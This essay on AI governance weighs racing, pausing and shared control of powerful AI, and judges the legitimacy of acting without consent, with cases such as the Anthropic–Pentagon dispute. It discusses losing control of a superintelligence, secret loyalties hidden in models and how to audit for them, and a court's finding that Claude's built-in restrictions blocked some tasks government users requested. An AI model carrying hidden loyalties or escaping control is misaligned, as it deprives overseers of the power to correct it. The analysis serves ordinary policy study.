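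Alexander thinks people have overcorrected. Until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a pause was unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. After ChatGPT's release alerted the public, a pause seemed more achievable, and newcomers to the field either hadn't heard of the older plan or thought it was a trick to speed up AI. He still wants people to work hardest for Plan A and keep Plan C as a backup.

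In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander on economic grounds. Monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes stopping now less urgent.

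The lead may be too short to help much. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is in effect already following a plan of this kind, and that on present trends it will have a lead of less than a month to use. A month is enough to rerun some tests and fix a known fault, but probably not to solve a problem researchers have worked on for many years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that Plan A may well fail and that people should care about their chances if it does. But he thinks any reasonable call to stop probably helps with Plan C too. A company whose employees might resign publicly has a stronger reason to keep its promise to pause.

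*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a middle course in which a leading company stops its research on more capable models, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company could define the pause itself, without waiting for an agreement. Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory, arguing that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier than persuading them to pause, because a conditional agreement makes them promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually do. But under Irving's plan the company would still have to judge whether its rivals were following, and the shorter its lead, the less time it could wait to find out.

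### Buterin's reply

Buterin's reply on November 28 uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, such as punches, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, which work better for the good. He considered logical argument asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because the side that is right can produce better evidence. He argued that anyone who relies on symmetric weapons can win only by luck.

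Buterin argues that Plan C breaks this rule. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he considers openly domineering. Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but Buterin says the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the planners argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that they should build it first because they are the good ones. But a lead in computing power or research would help a company with bad intentions, or one that is wrong about its own goodness, just as much as a good one.

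He also applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that trusted itself tried to get ahead, they would create the race that Plan C was supposed to make safer. He suggests that in many human conflicts, both sides have good reason to believe they are right.

Buterin blames a change in the AI community around San Francisco, from what he calls "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He means roughly that people used to look for rules that those who disagreed with them could also accept, and now they look for a group they trust and try to help it win. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

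EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his more practical objections. He doubts that the leader could stay in control under so much pressure, or that anyone can separate what makes a system capable from what makes it safe. If several companies followed Plan C, each might see another's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. Companies protecting a lead would have reason to keep secrets and trust fewer and fewer others. Buterin adds that the companies' plans for sharing the wealth mostly concern their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim.

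Having several careful companies would make Plan C harder in this way. Suppose two of them agree to pause, and one hears a rumor that the other is still training a model. The first company will lose the race if it keeps its promise and the rumor is true, but it will have ended the pause for nothing if it resumes training and the rumor is false. The companies would need to arrange inspections of one another's data centers before the critical moment, because that moment might last only a few weeks.

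Alexander replied on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply. He says he too prefers a bargain. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, which he accepts might fail. But he doesn't think the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He calls war evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

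Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

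Alexander's examples fit if a careful company would be much more likely than a careless one to keep control of its AI, since Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to destroy Ukraine whenever its soldiers fire them. If a careful company has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a careless one has a 50 percent chance, getting the careful one ahead helps a great deal. If the chances are 45 and 50 percent, it makes little difference, and the careful company's effort to stay ahead may bring the danger sooner, so Pace's doomsday device is the better comparison.

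Buterin's objection to concentrated power doesn't depend on those numbers, because a company with perfect control of a superintelligence could still abuse it. But spreading defensive tools would not stop a careless company from building one, so Alexander can fairly ask what Buterin would do in the last few months before that happened.

### Sharing control

Some designs try to limit both the number of people who can misuse an AI system and the power of any one holder. Tiered access gives more freedom to users who pass more checks. This reduces misuse by customers, but the developer still has full access. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse by their own people, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several outside parties.

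They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An army might use one company's model to control its drones and another's to check the orders the drones receive. A secret loyalty in one model would then be less likely to give anyone control of the whole force. The suppliers would have to be truly independent, because a secret loyalty could spread if one supplier trained its model on another's outputs.

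Shared keys spread control more directly. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several people. Suppose any three of five people should be able to recover the key. A computer draws a random parabola, hides the key at one point on it, and gives each person a different point. Any three people can combine their points to work out the parabola and find the key, but two people together learn nothing about it.

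If each of the five keyholders had an independent 5 percent chance of agreeing to an abuse, the chance that at least three would agree would be about 0.1 percent. The keyholders can also block a legitimate defense by refusing or failing to answer. If each had a 10 percent chance of doing so in an emergency, they would block the defense about 1 percent of the time. Requiring all five keys instead of three would raise that to 41 percent. Buterin's soft pause requires every signature because, in that case, he is more afraid of failing to stop.

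Keys protect a model less once someone has unlocked it, since whoever runs the computer might copy the weights. Buterin has suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split the weights between jurisdictions. For example, one country could hold the first half of a model's layers and another the second half. Neither could run the model alone, and a thief would have to steal from both. But in a crisis, either country could stop the other from using the model.

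The split would also slow the model down. A language model sends every token through all its layers before it starts on the next. If a signal took a tenth of a second to travel between the two countries and back, the model could write at most about ten tokens a second in any one answer. It could still work on many answers at once, which might be enough for checking old software but not for stopping an attack that lasts a few seconds.

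Limiting how long companies can keep models secret would need no special hardware. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) adds a proposal that would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days during that time. This would stop the company's researchers from using one secret model after another to get further ahead of everyone else.

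Patel's rule could discourage companies from giving defenders a head start. If a company first gave a model to software defenders alone for 90 days, it would have to wait about 180 days in total before using the model to build the next one. A company in a close race might shorten the defenders' period or skip it. Regulators could count that period toward the rule's 90 days, but then most of the public would still be shut out while the company prepared to build a successor.

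## What would make it legitimate to stabilize the world without everyone's consent?

Splitting keys or model weights limits what any one holder can do, but it doesn't give the holders a right to act on everyone else's behalf. No plan for stabilizing the world could first get the consent of all eight billion people. A plan could still be legitimate if it respected basic rights, worked better than the alternatives, and gave the people it affected enough information and power to challenge it. The entente falls well short of these conditions, and the AI companies' cyber programs partly meet them. Much of d/acc hardly needs to meet them, because measures such as installing an air filter don't give anyone power over others.

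### Doing good and having the right to do it

In April 2021 the FBI announced that it had removed malicious software from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not asked for help. Hackers had installed back doors through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and many owners had failed to remove them. A court had authorized the operation, and the FBI tried to notify the owners.

If a private company had done the same thing without going to court, the back doors would still be gone and the owners would have gained just as much. But the company would have had no right to enter their computers, and an owner whose email stopped working might never have learned who was to blame. Whether an action does good, whether the actor has the right to take it, and whether the people affected can contest it are separate questions.

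Supporters of defense-first strategies mostly argue about whether their plans would do good. Jack Clark has suggested that people may need to release AI agents that act like white blood cells, which would raise the other two questions for millions of machines at once.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, which make rules for the world without a world government. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which an institution can lack even if it is useful or widely accepted. If an institution has that right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule.

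They reject the simplest standard, the consent of every state. Many governments abuse their own people and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring their agreement would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". The consent of democracies is worth more but isn't enough. A weak democracy may join an institution only because staying out would be ruinous, so its consent is hardly free. Voters also tend to neglect foreigners, and many of the people affected don't live in democracies. A world democracy would give everyone a say, but the authors don't expect one in the foreseeable future.

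Their own standard combines several tests:

- Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should normally continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and its conduct should roughly match its stated rules and goals.
- Outsiders must be able to get usable information about it, criticize it, and press for changes, including changes to the list of people it answers to.

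The last test matters because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Bank, which has long been accountable to its largest donors. That accountability does little for people in the countries that borrow from it.

A company or a military alliance isn't quite the kind of body they had in mind. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and democratic publics, and Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that scholars now also study the legitimacy of private and mixed schemes. Most global institutions don't use force, so a coalition that could compel other countries to obey should have to meet at least this standard, and probably a stricter one.

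### The problem with kind power

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which draws on ancient Rome, would object that good results can hide a loss of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but could at any time, so the slave has to keep the master happy.

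Suppose a coalition with superior AI has prevented every major war and pandemic for thirty years. A small country wants to tax the coalition's AI companies. Nobody has threatened the country, but its finance minister drops the tax out of worry that the coalition might respond by slowing the next shipment of vaccines.

Buchanan and Keohane let a large benefit partly make up for other failings. A republican would be much less willing to do so when the failing is the absence of any check on power.

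Thomas Simpson objected in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that the republican view seems to make everyone unfree, since enough of a person's neighbors could always band together against that person. I think the sensible version of the republican demand is about how hard it is for them to do so.

A check has to make abuse difficult and damaging to the abuser, even if abuse remains possible. Dividing a model's weights between two countries does this, but a promise to behave well does so only if someone else can enforce it.

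### Ten well-meaning actors

Unilateral action is risky even when nobody wants to abuse power. Suppose ten companies could each release AI agents that repair other people's computers across the internet, and that doing so would in fact cause more harm than good. Each company studies the question independently and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

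1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone and is also the most likely to be mistaken. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Something like this happened in August 2003, when someone released a worm called Welchia. It broke into computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It also produced so much traffic that it jammed networks.

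The 40 percent figure applies if the companies make mistakes independently. If all ten asked the same AI model for advice, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would fall toward 5 percent. But they would also be less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues want anyone in this position to be more reluctant to act alone. The actors could share their evidence, though this may not settle the disagreement. An actor could also ask what it should believe if all the others had decided against acting. In one of their examples, if only one actor is able to act, it should go ahead whenever it estimates the value of acting to be above zero. With two such actors, the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be above 1, the size of a typical error in an estimate.

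Or the actors could defer to the group while still disagreeing with it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed under guidelines set at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

The group rule matters a great deal. In the table, each of the ten is also assumed to have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial act.

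| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may proceed | 40% | Almost zero |
| A majority must agree | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.01% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 40% |

Majority voting looks nearly perfect here only because the mistakes are independent. The table also doesn't address who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three actors able to take an action favor it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A vote among ten AI companies would exclude nearly everyone who owns a computer.

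Requiring everyone's consent has the same weakness as the last row, on a larger scale. If each of the UN's 193 members had an independent 1 percent chance of vetoing a good plan, the plan would fail 86 percent of the time.

Individuals who defied their peers have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They concede that unilateral action may have been good for humanity overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites that concession in arguing against them. But Ellsberg's leak gave the public information it could use to judge its government and contest a policy. A company that launched a superintelligence to beat a careless rival, as in Scott Alexander's Plan C, would be making a decision that others might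 never be able to reverse.

### When waiting is also a choice

Supporters of unilateral action can reply that waiting for consent also harms people who never agreed to wait. If infections with an engineered virus double every three days, a government that spends ten days consulting its neighbors before acting will face about ten times as many cases.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that fails one or two of their tests may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct the failure.

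The actor who wants emergency power is often the one who decides whether there is an emergency. The unilateralist's curse applies to that decision too, because if ten actors each have a small chance of seeing an emergency that isn't there, the chance that at least one of them will is larger.

The Roman Republic had a partial answer. In a crisis, one of the consuls, its chief magistrates, appointed a dictator for no more than six months, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator did not declare the emergency himself, and his power expired automatically. The arrangement lasted for centuries, but it did not stop Julius Caesar, who had an army's support, from becoming dictator for life.

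The appeal to emergency is strongest for brief, reversible measures, such as isolating an infected laptop, and much weaker for a plan that would permanently change who holds power in the world.

### A company that chooses whom to protect first

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws and which would have to wait. It did not ask for the consent of everyone who might suffer if attackers got a similar model first.

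The program does fairly well on benefit and basic rights. Repairs to shared software protect people who have never heard of Anthropic, and a company is normally free not to sell a dangerous product. Most of those left out were no worse off than if Anthropic had kept the model to itself. The exception is that people who can't update quickly may be in more danger after a repair, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw the patch fixed.

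The fact that Anthropic has the tools to protect every water company in the world isn't enough to show that it must do so. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assigning a duty to whoever has the resources without asking how to share the burden fairly.

The program does worse at giving outsiders a way to contest it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck used it to argue that Claude exaggerates how serious the flaws are. Buchanan and Keohane's standard relies on outside critics like him. But Garrity can't make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic can withdraw a defender's access at its sole discretion.

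The US government does have that kind of power, and when it acted in June 2026, foreign defenders went without access the longest. So Anthropic answers mainly to Washington and to its own customers, much as the World Bank answers to its donors. Anthropic could improve this by giving reasons when it rejects an applicant and letting an outside panel hear appeals. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, which would be better still, provided that people outside the United States and its allies had a say in it.

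### A coalition that seeks superiority for everyone's good

Dario Amodei could defend the entente with Buchanan and Keohane's argument that legitimacy doesn't require universal consent. China's government opposes exclusive groups like the entente, but under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an autocracy's objection doesn't make a coalition of democracies illegitimate. The continuing consent of the coalition's members would count considerably toward its legitimacy.

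But the coalition would also have power over people outside it. Citizens of China would have to live with its decisions, though neither their own government nor the coalition's members would have to answer to them. Poor countries might agree to support the coalition, but their consent might not be voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak state's decision to join the WTO is hardly voluntary when staying out would do it so much harm. A country that can have AI-designed medicines only if it supports the coalition is in much the same position.

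Military superiority makes the coalition even harder to challenge. Armies keep their best weapons secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the coalition was keeping its word. If they found out it had broken its word, they would be too weak to do much about it. Amodei's limits on how democracies may use AI would help only as long as the members held themselves to them. Drexler doubted that people would trust a single superintelligent agent to run the world for their benefit, and a coalition that nobody could resist would face similar distrust.

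The coalition can best justify acting without everyone's consent by appealing to emergency, since an autocracy with a runaway lead in AI might be far worse. That argument could support a temporary lead but can't easily support Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", because an emergency measure is supposed to end. The coalition would have a stronger claim if its members' parliaments had to renew its military program every few years, and if countries outside it could inspect the program. Its generals would probably object, though, because inspectors would learn some of its secrets.

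### Technology released without a vote

Most of what Vitalik Buterin wants people to build needs no special authority. A family that filters the air in its home exercises no power over the neighbors and may save them from an infection. Ultraviolet lamps in a school and tests of a town's sewage affect people who haven't agreed to them, but a school board or town council can make those decisions, and voters can replace its members.

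Publishing a powerful open-weight model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, puts some of the risk on everyone who depends on flawed software. If several developers have similar models, the one least worried about the danger decides for all of them whether such a model is published, which is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

A republican can still see a benefit in the release, because it leaves defenders less dependent on the favor of Anthropic, OpenAI or the US government. Open release reduces this kind of domination, but it also exposes people to a danger they had no chance to vote on.

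The worse the danger a model poses, the more consultation its developer owes other people. For a model that mainly finds software flaws, it might be enough to give outsiders a notice period in which to test the model and object before its weights become public. Buterin's liability rules would add some accountability afterward. Neither measure would be enough for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

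### Who commands a democracy's AI?

Amodei wants AI companies and democratic governments to check each other, and a 2026 dispute between his company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon tested that idea. Anthropic let national security agencies use Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI contracts to allow any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

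The government's case begins with democracy, because voters can replace a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of Anthropic. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. Its main objection was therefore to a company having the final say. The Pentagon also had a practical worry, that a commander can't rely on a tool that may fail to carry out an order during a battle. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

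Anthropic's side can answer that "any lawful use" is a weak limit when lawmakers wrote the laws before AI could analyze millions of conversations. A company may refuse to sell on terms it thinks dangerous, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the government was calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

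The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the Pentagon's actions "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

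In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, ruling two to one under a different law. The majority wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

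The government has a better claim to command than a company does. A contract is a poor substitute for a law because it covers only one company's models, and that company may later change its mind. Congress could decide whether to prohibit these uses for every supplier. Until it does, a company's refusal to take part may be one of the few checks there are.

Anthropic has the better argument about punishment. If the government can damage a company's other business for insisting on limits, other companies will learn not to insist on them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Pentagon. The public would then hear less about how its government wants to use AI, which it needs to know to contest those uses.

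Neither side's position gives foreigners much protection. Anthropic's surveillance rule covered only Americans, although a coalition with the strongest AI would have its greatest power over people elsewhere.

### The war in Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

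Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which is plausible because US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. But nobody has publicly established what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says people make the final decisions.

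Whatever Claude's role was, the word "defensive" does little to limit how AI is used. Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have ruled out helping people choose targets in another country. A company can supply AI to defend a democracy, but the government decides whom to fight, and people disagree about whether a given war is defensive. A strategy that promises to use AI only for defense therefore needs someone other than the commander to judge whether a use is defensive.

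### Paris and the United Nations

Two appeals in November 2026 might give such judgments a wider basis. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, including Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They agreed that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone.

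The signers' most useful promises concern information. They agreed to develop common ways of testing powerful models and to publish the results that aren't sensitive. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down their models, even during training. If they keep these promises, outsiders can more easily tell whether a company's claims about its models are true.

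However, the signers did not agree on any penalties for breaking a promise, and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that a French safety group thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration also leaves open who should get a protective model first, and when a coalition may use AI against other countries. It could help people scrutinize a defense-first strategy, but it doesn't authorize anyone to carry one out.

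Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would at least put the standards in front of both the United States and China.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The UN includes almost every country, so it could give a voice to many people whom the entente and the AI companies leave out. Independent overseers could also provide information that doesn't come from the company or army they are examining.

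But a secretary-general can only make requests. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. Bostrom and colleagues use that veto as an example of how one actor can spoil an initiative that the others support. A framework that needed every government's approval would also give autocracies the veto that Buchanan and Keohane warned against.

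A more modest agreement might avoid some of this. For example, countries could agree that anyone who finds a serious flaw in the software of another country's power grid must warn the grid's operators, however the two governments get along. That would give defenders outside the coalition a claim to some protection without requiring the world to agree on who should lead. Even so, Guterres's deadline is a year away, much longer than the head start Project Glasswing gave defenders.
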